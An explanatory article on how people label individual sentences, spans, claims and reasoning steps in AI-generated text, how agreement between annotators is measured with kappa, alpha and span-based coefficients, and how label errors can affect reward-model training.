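# Human scoring of individual sentences in AI-generated text: annotator agreement, label errors and their effect on training

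## How people score the parts of a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The companies and research groups that build these models rely on people, called annotators, to judge their answers. Annotators may be crowdworkers, translators or physicians, depending on the text. An annotator often reads a whole answer and gives it one score, or reads two answers and picks the better one.

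Segment-level annotation is more detailed than scoring the whole answer, because the annotator judges each part separately. A segment is any part that receives its own label, such as a sentence, a clause, a single factual claim, a highlighted stretch of words or one step of a calculation. Granularity is the size of the segments, and a flag is a label that marks a segment as containing an error. Developers compute quality scores from these labels and train models on them, so a mistaken label can distort a published comparison or train a model to behave in the wrong way.

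### What one score for a whole answer leaves out

Suppose an annotator gives 3 out of 5 to an answer with nine sound sentences and one that contains an invented date. From the score alone, a developer cannot tell whether the annotator objected to the date, the style or something missing. A flag on the faulty sentence would show that the date was the problem. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) raise this issue for training data in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. When annotators only choose between two long texts, nobody can tell which parts drove the choice. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) raise it in *CQA-Eval* for medical answers, where one text can mix safe and unsafe advice.

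A whole-answer score may also reflect qualities that the annotator was not supposed to rate. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, written by other physicians, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when raters judged single sentences. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and the researchers suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and elaboration for correctness, but this is a conjecture because the study did not vary length on its own. Still, the same group of raters scored the same texts both ways, so much of the 0.21 gap must come from how they were asked to rate them.

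### The main labelling formats

In an invented example, a user asks how long Apollo 11 took to reach the Moon and who walked there, and a model replies in four sentences. Two of them contain errors. The correct facts are that 16 to 20 July is four days, and that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Neil Armstrong while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. The table shows how an annotator might label this answer in five formats.

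| Sentence | Error? | Rating ("this is correct") | Marked span | Verdict per atomic claim | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969. | No | Agree | None | Lift-off on 16 July 1969: supported | Correct |
| It landed on the Moon on 20 July, five days later. | Yes | Partially agree | "five": arithmetic, minor | Landing on 20 July: supported. Five days after lift-off: not supported | Incorrect |
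| Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins then walked on the surface. | Yes | Disagree | "Michael Collins": wrong fact, major | Armstrong walked there: supported. Collins walked there: not supported | No label |
| The crew returned to Earth on 24 July. | No | Agree | None | Return on 24 July: supported | No label |

The simplest of these methods is a yes/no label for each sentence. It shows where both errors are but doesn't distinguish a subtraction mistake from naming the wrong astronaut.

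Ratings let annotators express degrees of agreement. In the format of Bologna and colleagues, the annotator sees the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rates that sentence on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The sentence ratings are then combined into a verdict on the whole answer, a step called aggregation. The researchers counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant. They also merged the five points into three because they judged that the finer distinctions added little besides variability. In the Apollo example, this merges "partially agree" with "agree", so the rating no longer reflects the arithmetic slip.

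Free marking of spans leaves the annotator to choose where an error starts and ends. Machine translation has the most developed versions. In the protocol that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, propose, the annotator highlights every error in a translation, grades it as minor (the style, grammar or word choice could be better) or major (the meaning has seriously changed, or the text is hard to read), and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. An older protocol, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also requires an error type from a fixed list, and researchers usually turn its marks into a score by formula:

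score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

The Apollo answer gets −6. Another annotator might decide that "five" changes the meaning and grade it as major, which would make the score −10. Kocmi and colleagues note that the formula doesn't adjust for length, so the same text pasted in twice would score twice as badly. Omissions are hard to mark because an absent fact has no location in the text. The interface used by Kocmi and colleagues includes the word "missing" for annotators to highlight, whereas Wu and colleagues asked about completeness only for the answer as a whole.

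An atomic claim is a short statement that contains a single piece of information, and one sentence may hold several. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a measure that splits an answer into atomic claims, checks each against a chosen source such as an encyclopedia, and reports the share that the source supports. The source supports four of the six claims in the Apollo answer, so the answer scores 67%, although half of its sentences contain an error. The measure covers only what the model wrote, so a model that makes fewer claims may score higher. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the measure: whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. The second is plainly false of many answers, since a reader who wanted to know who walked on the Moon, for example, will mind the wrong astronaut more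 than the miscounted day.

Labels on reasoning steps suit worked problems, especially in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They were given the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so the last two Apollo sentences have no step label and the wrong astronaut would go unnoticed. Other schemes label every step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning,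 requires a plus or a minus for each one, judged independently, though its instructions are written for models instead of people.

In recent work on reasoning, a model often labels the steps and people check some of the labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team labelled the steps of 50 solution attempts by hand and agreed with the labelling model 84% of the time. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 machine-made labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Correcting a label differs from supplying one because the checker sees the machine's label first and may be inclined to let it stand.

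### Evaluation and training

Developers use segment labels in two ways. The first is evaluation, where they average the labels. For example, Wu and colleagues compared models by the percentage of each model's sentences or clauses in which annotators found an error. The Apollo answer has a sentence-level error rate of 50%, and averaging this rate over hundreds of answers gives a figure for the model.

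Training uses human labels less directly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators first label a sample of a model's output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score a text. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts too far from its starting point, which helps keep its writing fluent. No person scores the answers at this last stage, so if the reward model has learned a mistake from the labels, the policy trains on that mistake.

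With whole-answer labels, the policy receives a single reward at the end of the answer, whereas with segment labels it can receive one at the end of every segment. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the reward model classifies each segment, and the policy receives +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error", multiplied by a weight for the type of error. A flawless reward model would give the Apollo sentences +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the algorithm could discourage the two bad sentences without affecting the good ones.

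Narrow questions may also be easier for a reward model to learn. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model to predict which of two answers people preferred overall, and it was right on 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained to predict which answer left out less information, was right on 70.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. The models were small by present standards, and the two sets of pairs may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

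### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and difference of judgement

People who discuss the quality of labels often run together four things that can come apart.

Raw agreement is the share of segments to which two or more annotators give the same label. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that this figure can overstate reliability. Researchers therefore also report statistics such as kappa and alpha, which correct for matches expected by chance.

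Consistency is how well an annotator's labels match the same person's earlier labels. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat the same job after two months, only 29.3% of the errors marked under MQM overlapped, even partly, with an error that the same person had marked in the other round. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) followed an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions in the story. Months later the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. By contrast, *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that its author, who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents alone, gave recurring phrases the same part-of-speech labels 99.3% of the time across rounds weeks or months apart. The author concedes that formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently,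 and the figure does not show that a second Latinist would have chosen the same labels.

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. Annotators can make two kinds of error: a miss, when they leave a bad segment unflagged, and a false flag, when they flag a good one. Kocmi and colleagues tested for misses by replacing part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the planted error in 76% of cases under MQM and in 56% under the simpler protocol. But those who used the simpler protocol gave the damaged version a lower overall score 86% of the time, so in many cases they had probably noticed the damage and not bothered to highlight it. These cases still count as misses for anyone who trains a model on the highlights.

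Two annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose both flag the "five days" in the Apollo answer but pass the sentence about Armstrong and Collins, because each remembers that Collins flew on Apollo 11 and checks no further. Their raw agreement across the four sentences is 100%, yet each has mislabeled one of them. Even careful annotators would all make this mistake if the guidelines told them to check only dates and numbers. James points out that agreement establishes reliability but not validity, since annotators may apply an oversimplified or biased scheme very consistently.

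Annotators sometimes disagree without anyone making a mistake. When judging whether each Apollo sentence is relevant to the question, one annotator might mark the return date as padding while another sees it as useful context, and the guidelines may not settle who is right. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call such legitimate differences "human label variation" and distinguish them from errors such as a misread instruction or a misclick. A statistical case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular annotators, a pattern that random carelessness would not produce.

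Telling label errors from legitimate minority views takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. In a second round, they judged the explanations, including their own. On one item, a single annotator had chosen "follows" against four votes for "contradicts". No one, including that annotator, stood by the explanation for "follows" in the second round, so the researchers counted the label as an error. If the annotator had defended the explanation, the label would have been kept as a minority view. Label noise is the difference between the recorded label and the one that the guidelines, correctly applied, would give, so neither label is noise when the guidelines allow two answers.

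### One hundred sentences and two annotators

Suppose two annotators, A and B, check the same 100 sentences from a model's answers for factual errors. Both flag the same 6, each flags 4 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 86.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **A does not flag** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

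A and B give the same label to 6 + 86 = 92 of the 100 sentences, so their raw agreement is 92%. How often they are right depends on the prevalence of errors (the share of sentences that really contain one), which the table doesn't show. If only the 6 sentences they both flagged contain errors, prevalence is 6%, and each annotator has missed none but wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 good sentences, about 4%. If all 14 sentences with at least one flag contain errors, prevalence is 14%, and each annotator has raised no false flags but missed 4 of the 14, about 29%. There may also be errors among the 86 sentences that both annotators passed, as both passed Michael Collins, and comparing their labels cannot reveal those errors.

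## Measuring agreement on sentences and on marked spans

Annotators A and B gave the same label to 92 of their 100 sentences, but 86 of those were sentences that neither of them flagged. Two careless annotators who passed nearly everything would also have agreed on most of those 86. Statisticians have devised several coefficients meant to correct for this kind of chance agreement. The coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, and when errors are rare, the same set of labels can look reliable under one coefficient and poor under another.

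### Raw agreement and the corrections for chance

Raw agreement between two annotators is a simple count, but with three or more, researchers usually compare the annotators in pairs. If two of three annotators flag a sentence and the third does not, only one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on that sentence is 33%. Mathet notes in *The Agreement Measure γcat* that another method counts the annotators who side with the majority, which gives 67% for the same three labels. A percentage from three or more annotators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

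Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of matches that chance alone would produce. The coefficient is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning, according to the University of York's teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*. Under the formula, the coefficient can never be higher than the raw agreement, which gives readers a way to check published figures. *On the Same Page?* (Castilho, 2020), a study of professional translators judging machine translation, reports a kappa of 0.88 and raw agreement of 63% for one task, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

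**Cohen's kappa** is the usual choice for two annotators. Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960. As Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explain, he took each annotator's own rate of using each label as given and assumed that the two annotators label independently of each other. A and B each flag 10% of the sentences. Two people who flagged one sentence in ten at random would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so expected agreement is 82%. Then

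Cohen's kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56

**Fleiss' kappa**, from 1971, works for any number of annotators, as long as every segment receives the same number of labels. It uses the average agreement over pairs of annotators, and it pools everyone's labels to find the expected agreement. If q is the share of flags among all labels, then

expected agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A and B produced 20 flags among 200 labels, so q is 0.1, which again gives chance agreement of 82% and a kappa of 0.56. The two kappas differ only when annotators flag at different rates. If A had flagged 14 sentences and B had flagged 6 of those, raw agreement would still be 92% and Fleiss' kappa 0.556, but Cohen's kappa would rise slightly to 0.563, because annotators with different flagging rates would agree less often by chance.

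**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, stresses that no label may pair with itself, so the second draw comes from the remaining 199. The chance of drawing one flag and one pass is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181, and alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.181 = 0.558. In a large dataset this correction becomes negligible and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

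Researchers choose alpha mainly because it can handle numerical ratings and missing labels, as when some sentences have three labels and others two. With numerical ratings, they can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 1 against 2. With missing labels, an ordinary kappa would require them to discard the incomplete sentences, whereas alpha keeps these and gives equal weight to every label on a sentence with at least two. Mathet tested the alternatives by deleting a quarter of the labels from a complete set by six annotators, and repeated this a million times. All the methods gave the right agreement on average, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.073 with alpha's weighting and 0.285 when he discarded incomplete items.

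**Randolph's kappa** ignores how often annotators use each label. Expected agreement is 1 divided by the number of available labels, as if chance meant tossing a fair coin between "flag" and "pass". That makes it 50% here:

Randolph's kappa = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

The argument for this version is that nobody told A and B how many sentences to flag, so the baseline should not depend on their flag rates. At least one clinical study of sentence ratings reports this coefficient.

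A last option is to leave out the sentences that both annotators passed and measure agreement on flags alone:

agreement on flags = 2 × (segments both flag) / (A's flags + B's flags) = 2 × 6 / 20 = 0.60

Agreement on flags is the same quantity as the F1 score that machine-learning researchers use to compare predictions with correct answers. It has no correction for chance, but Cohen's kappa approaches it as both annotators pass more sentences. Suppose A and B read another 900 sentences and pass every one. Raw agreement rises to 99.2% and Randolph's kappa to 0.98, while Cohen's kappa moves only from 0.56 to 0.596, just below the 0.60 agreement on flags. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (2017) covers the same situation in medicine, where a radiologist reports abnormal findings and doesn't list the normal ones. The article derives a form of Cohen's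 kappa by assuming that the number of possible findings is very large.

### The dispute over rare errors

In the table below, raw agreement stays at 92% and only the number of errors the annotators flag changes. The first column of figures is the running example. In the next column, each annotator flags 32 sentences, and 28 of these are flagged by both. In the last, each flags 4 sentences, with none in common.

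| | 10 flags each, 6 shared | 32 flags each, 28 shared | 4 flags each, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement (Cohen) | 82% | 56% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on flags | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Critics of Cohen's kappa object to the jump from 0.56 to 0.82 because A and B disagree about eight sentences in both cases. A project that required a kappa of at least 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, would reject the first set of labels and accept the second. The statistician Gwet calls such results paradoxes and credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing them in 1990.

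A more basic objection is that Cohen's formula treats a flag rate of 10% as a habit that annotators would keep up even if they were guessing. But A and B may have passed 90% of the sentences because they read them carefully and found nothing wrong. The low rate would then reflect the text, and kappa would be discounting agreement that came from careful reading. In an extreme case from Castilho's data, two translators who checked 32 machine-translated documents agreed that every one contained an error. Raw and expected agreement were both 100%, so the formula became 0 divided by 0. For three translators on another set of documents, raw agreement was 88% and kappa was −0.07. The arithmetic is the same as for A and B, although errors in Castilho's documents were nearly universal instead of rare.

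The main reason to use Cohen's kappa is in the last column of the table, where the two annotators never flag the same sentence. A developer has no reason to trust any of their flags, but Randolph's kappa is still 0.84. Randolph's kappa depends only on raw agreement and the number of labels, so adding obviously clean text raises it. Adding a label can also raise it. If the guidelines offered a third label, "severe error", that neither annotator used, expected agreement would fall to 33% and Randolph's kappa would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, even though every sentence kept the same labels.

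Gwet's remedy, AC1, sets expected agreement for two labels at 2q(1 − q), where q is again the share of flags. Expected agreement is therefore low (18% in the running example) when errors are rare, and AC1 stays high when raw agreement is high. This avoids the low values that critics of kappa complain of, but AC1 is also 0.91 for the annotators who never flag the same sentence.

All of these coefficients depend on the text as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each miss 20% of the bad sentences and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If 5% of the sentences contain errors, Cohen's kappa will be about 0.52 and Randolph's 0.89. If the same annotators read a text in which 30% of the sentences contain errors, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.67 and Randolph's falls to 0.75. A difference in Cohen's kappa between two projects may therefore reflect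 a difference in the share of sentences with errors, and switching to Randolph's kappa only reverses the direction of the bias.

Much of the dispute over these measures is resolved once the purpose of the labels is clear. A developer who wants to know how often two people will give the same verdict on the next sentence can use raw agreement. A developer who plans to train a model on the flags needs to know whether a second person would have flagged the same sentences. For that purpose, 0.60 is far more informative than 0.84, because the 86 sentences that both annotators passed account for most of the higher figure. Cohen's kappa is also a reasonable single number for that purpose when errors are rare, provided nobody compares it across texts with very different error rates. Researchers could spare readers the choice of measure by reporting the four counts, from which anyone can calculate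 every row of the table.

### Spans whose boundaries the annotators choose

All of these formulas need a list of segments that every annotator labels, and there is no such list when annotators mark spans freely. In the sentence "It landed on the Moon on 20 July, five days later", one annotator may highlight "five" and another "five days later". They have found the same error, but it isn't obvious whether to count this as a match, a partial match or two separate marks. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) use the technical term "unitizing" for this task, in which annotators decide where the units are as well as how to label them.

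One simple approach is to treat each character as a segment and ask whether it lies inside or outside a span. **Character-level F1** is then the agreement on flags, counted in characters:

character F1 = 2 × (characters both mark) / (characters A marks + characters B marks)

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators revising earlier error marks, uses a version that also accounts for severity. A character that both annotators mark earns half credit if one calls the error minor and the other calls it major.

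**Krippendorff's unitized alpha** compares lengths of text in a similar way but corrects for chance. Krippendorff defined several versions, because annotators can agree on where the units are and still disagree on their type. In his worked example, two observers mark nine units in total on a line 76 units long. The coefficient that scores only whether a stretch is marked or blank is 0.337. One that also takes the categories into account is 0.343, and one that leaves out the stretches both observers left blank is 0.488. Researchers don't always make clear in their papers which coefficient they used.

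**Gamma**, which Mathet and two colleagues introduced in 2015, compares whole spans. It matches the spans from different annotators that most plausibly mark the same thing, leaving some unpaired, by choosing the set of pairings with the lowest total difference in position and category. It then reshuffles the annotations at random many times to estimate the difference expected by chance. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of the actual difference to the chance difference. Mathet concedes that pairing two spans is "a bet" on what the annotators meant.

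A pair of spans from Thellmann and colleagues shows how much these methods can differ. A German translation tells the reader to take a hot toe separator and apply it to the face. The human annotator marked 60 characters, from "hot" to the end of the instruction. Another span in the data starts one word earlier and stops before the mention of the face. It is 40 characters long, and 34 of those are inside the human span.

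Character F1 is 2 × 34 / (60 + 40) = 0.68, or 0.34 if the annotators chose different severities. For unitized alpha one also needs the length of the text. Suppose it has 1,000 characters and no other marks. The annotators disagree about 26 characters that only the human marked and 6 that only the other span covers, so observed disagreement is 32/1,000 = 0.032. For the expected disagreement, pool the 2,000 character labels, of which 100 are inside a span and 1,900 outside. Krippendorff doesn't allow a span to pair with itself, so the calculation leaves out 60² + 40² = 5,200 pairs:

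expected disagreement = 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000² − 5,200) = 0.095

unitized alpha = 1 − 0.032 / 0.095 = 0.66

Calculating gamma's correction for chance takes a computer, but its usual measure of distance is easy to work out by hand. The starts differ by 6 characters and the ends by 26, for a total of 32, or 0.32 of the spans' combined length. Squaring that gives 0.10, a small difference. Researchers who only count matched spans must first decide how much overlap is enough. Thellmann and colleagues divide the overlap by the length of the shorter span and accept 0.8 or more. Here 34/40 is 0.85, so the two spans count as a complete match.

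| Method | Score for this pair |
|---|---|
| Identical boundaries required | 0 |
| Character F1, different severities | 0.34 |
| Unitized alpha, marked against unmarked, 1,000 characters | 0.66 |
| Character F1, same severity | 0.68 |
| Overlap of at least 0.8 of the shorter span | 1 |

Unitized alpha depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the spans, just as Cohen's kappa depends on the number of clean sentences. In a text of 200 characters, alpha for the same two spans would be 0.59, and it approaches their character F1 of 0.68 as the text gets longer.

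Measures that count characters also give long errors more weight than short ones. Suppose one annotator marks both errors in the Apollo answer, "five" (4 characters) and "Michael Collins" (15 characters), while another marks only one of them. Character F1 is 0.88 if the second annotator marks the astronaut and 0.35 if they mark the number. Counting whole spans gives 0.67 in both cases. Mathet criticizes length-based measures for the same reason. In his example, two annotators agree on the category of "Barack Hussein Obama II" but disagree on "Obama", so they agree on half of the units but on 80% of the words. His point also applies to factual errors, where one wrong digit can do more harm than a clumsy paragraph. It is weaker for style, where the researcher may want to know how much text is affected.

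The choice of measure also changes published results. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared several rounds of human error marks on translations from a 2023 shared task. Agreement was 0.51 when spans that shared a single character counted as a match and 0.43 when the researchers counted overlapping characters. Riley and colleagues took their texts from the same shared task and found agreement between 0.31 and 0.35 for first-pass marks by different people. They used only the news texts and gave half credit when marks differed in severity, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.31 may reflect formula and genre as much as the annotators.

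Thellmann and colleagues had five automatic systems mark errors in 225 passages. Unitized alpha for the position of the spans was only 0.128, and ordinary alpha for whether a passage contained any error was even lower, at 0.037, although that question is much easier. Prevalence may explain the lower value. The human annotators had marked about six spans per passage on average, so passages without errors were probably scarce, and when one label is rare, even a few disagreements over it bring alpha close to zero.

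### Sentences from the same answer

An agreement figure from 100 sentences is only an estimate, and researchers usually put a confidence interval around it. Disagreements tend to cluster within answers, which violates the assumption behind the textbook formulas that sentences are independent. A model that gets the launch date wrong may go on to miscount the days of the flight, and an annotator who believes that Michael Collins walked on the Moon will pass every later sentence that builds on that error. Some answers are also harder to judge than others.

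Suppose the 100 sentences of the running example come from ten answers of ten sentences each, and all eight disagreements fall in two of the answers, four in each. The usual formula doesn't account for this clustering and gives a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, and a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 97%. If we instead treat each answer as one observation, eight of the ten observations have 100% agreement and two have 60%. Their standard deviation is 0.169, so the standard error of the mean is 0.169/√10 = 0.053, about twice as large.

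The bootstrap is a convenient way to turn this into an interval. The researcher draws ten answers at random from the ten, allowing repeats and keeping each answer's sentences together, and computes the agreement. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here a draw will usually contain zero to five copies of the two answers with disagreements, so the interval runs from 80% to 100%. Resampling single sentences would give 86% to 97%, a little more than half the width. Ten answers are too few for any method to be very exact, but the narrower interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

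A general formula shows how the problem grows with the length of the answers. If each answer has n sentences, and ρ is the correlation between disagreements within an answer, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.7 for ten sentences per answer and 2.6 for thirty. Labelling more sentences from the same answers therefore adds much less information than labelling new answers. If the disagreements are spread evenly across answers, ρ is close to zero or negative and the naive interval does no harm, but checking this requires looking at the answers separately.

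The same bootstrap method works for kappa, alpha and the span measures if the researcher recomputes the whole coefficient, including expected agreement, for every draw. Gwet notes that people generally used the bootstrap for alpha because alpha's formula is complicated, and he offers a direct formula for the variance. When errors are very rare, some draws may contain no flags, which leaves kappa undefined. Thellmann and colleagues resampled whole passages 2,500 times and found that span agreement between GPT-5.2 and the human annotators was 0.53 on their matching rule, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.57.

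Sometimes even a whole answer is too small a unit to resample. The Chinese–English data of Riley and colleagues contain 3,952 translations, but these come from 16 translators, nearly all of them automatic systems, who each translated the same 247 passages from 25 documents. An ambiguous idiom in one passage may cause annotators to disagree about all 16 translations. Almaghout and colleagues therefore kept all translations of a source passage together in each of their 10,000 draws. Keeping whole documents together would be more cautious, especially where the same few annotators handle all of a document.

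Resampling answers or documents measures how much the result depends on the choice of text, but not how much it depends on the choice of annotators, which can matter just as much when there are only two. Castilho had two translators judge whether each of 500 sentences contained an error, and their kappa was 0.28. When she added a third translator's labels for the same sentences, kappa fell to 0.16.

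## How well annotators agree in practice

In two studies that compared labels on fixed segments, such as whole sentences, two annotators gave the same label to 83% to 93% of the segments. Agreement is much lower when researchers compare individual marked errors. Even among professional translators, at best about half of the errors one person marks match those marked by the other. Agreement also depends on the annotators' background, the guidelines and the number of errors in the text, and published studies usually differ in all three.

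### Long answers to questions

Wu and colleagues collected their labels in 2023 on answers from T5-large, a small model even then, which they had trained on 1,000 examples to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Two crowdworkers independently highlighted the errors in each of 300 answers. The exact boundaries of the highlights rarely matched, so Wu and colleagues checked whether both workers had marked something in the same stretch of text. For irrelevant or repetitive material, they divided the answers at commas and semicolons, and the workers agreed on 83% of these sub-sentences. For factual errors, they used whole sentences, and agreement was 92%. Agreement on whether the answer as a whole left anything out was 85%.

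All three figures are raw percentages, but the researchers also published how often workers used each label, which allows a rough correction for chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete. Two people using that label at random at the same rate would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of answers, so 85% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60. Nearly half of the sub-sentences in the training data (7,379 of 15,438) had a relevance flag, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.66.

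Agreement on factual errors is harder to correct for chance because the flag rate is uncertain. The training data contain 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 with no error, which would make the rate 32%, but the researchers left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. The true rate is at least 10% (1,600/15,438), since there cannot be more sentences than the 15,438 sub-sentences. Kappa is therefore between 0.57 and 0.82. After the correction, annotators agree less on completeness than on irrelevance, and their agreement on factual errors could be the highest or lowest of the three.

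The workers also had several advantages. The researchers chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test, and sent them feedback throughout the project. Every worker saw the relevant passages and an answer written by a person. The guidelines required them to check facts strictly against the passages, so differences in general knowledge should have mattered little. The model often copied from the passages, and copied sentences are easy to verify. These figures are probably an upper limit on agreement between people who check a chatbot's answers with only a search engine, which is harder.

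Wu and colleagues add that workers agreed more on each of these questions than when they picked the better of two whole answers, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions. They give no agreement figure for the whole-answer choices, either beside the claim or in the appendix that analyses the feedback, so the size of the difference is unknown. The comparison may also have put the whole-answer method at a disadvantage, because workers chose between answers that the same small model had produced for the same question, and it is hard to agree on which of two nearly identical answers is better.

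In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked six experts to pick the better translation in each of 40 pairs, with one version by a professional and one by GPT-4. Agreement between any two experts ranged from 50% to 82.5% and averaged 62%. On Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% for any two-way choice, this average is 0.24, while the three percentages from Wu and colleagues become 0.66, 0.84 and 0.70. This large gap is in the direction Wu and colleagues claim, but it is weak support because the texts, annotators and questions all differ.

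### Errors in translations

The low agreement on whole translations led Yan and colleagues to try the more detailed MQM protocol. They covered six translation directions between Chinese, English, Russian and Hindi, plus technology and biomedical texts from Chinese into English, with 200 source sentences for each of the eight tasks. Segment-level agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.23 for Hindi into Chinese to 0.54 for English into Chinese. Span-level agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

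For comparison, Yan and colleagues calculated both coefficients for existing MQM labels on English–German translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose competitions supply much of the data in this field. The 2020 labels had a kappa of 0.21 and an alpha of 0.46, and the 2021 labels had 0.23 and 0.50. The averages they report for their own work, 0.32 and 0.56, appear to include these older datasets by mistake, because the eight new tasks alone average 0.35 and 0.57.

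Alpha and kappa measure different things, so the higher alpha in every row doesn't mean that annotators found it easier to agree on spans than on segments. The tasks also rank differently on the two coefficients. Russian into English has by far the highest alpha, 0.88, but only the fourth-highest kappa, 0.34.

Agreement on the new labels is higher than in the WMT figures, partly because of how the researchers collected them. Two experts per task first practised on ten groups of translations, compared their disagreements and revised their marks. They then labelled the rest separately, and two more experts reviewed the results and changed what they thought was wrong. Yan and colleagues credit this two-round process for the better agreement. The process may well have removed real mistakes, but reviewers who start from someone else's marks also tend to leave many of them in place, so agreement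 between reviewed labels is not the same as agreement between people who label from scratch.

Kocmi and colleagues tested whether annotators agree more on translation errors when they use Error Span Annotation (ESA), the team's simpler protocol without error types. For 2,027 passages translated from English into German, eight bilingual annotators produced one set of ESA labels, and ten translators from a different supplier produced another. Ten MQM specialists also produced a set of MQM labels, which the researchers compared with the official MQM labels from WMT 2023.

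The two groups agreed more under ESA than under MQM. Their passage scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 under ESA and 0.28 under MQM, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. When one group marked an error in a passage, annotators in the other group also marked one 67% of the time under ESA and 40% under MQM. For major errors, the figures were 85% and 63%.

The test was not entirely fair to MQM, as the researchers acknowledge. The official annotators had worked in a different interface and seen the translations in a different order. They had also marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the specialists marked 0.53. The two ESA groups were closer, at 0.45 and 1.00. When one group marks six times as many errors as the other, many passages will have marks from only one of them under any protocol. Some of ESA's advantage may therefore come from the choice of annotators.

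The same people repeated their work two months later, with less clear results. ESA again had the higher Pearson correlation between rounds, at 0.40 against 0.19 for MQM. But MQM had the higher Kendall's tau, which measures only how similarly the two rounds rank the passages, at 0.21 against 0.15 for ESA. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA scored higher on every measure, but their own table contradicts this.

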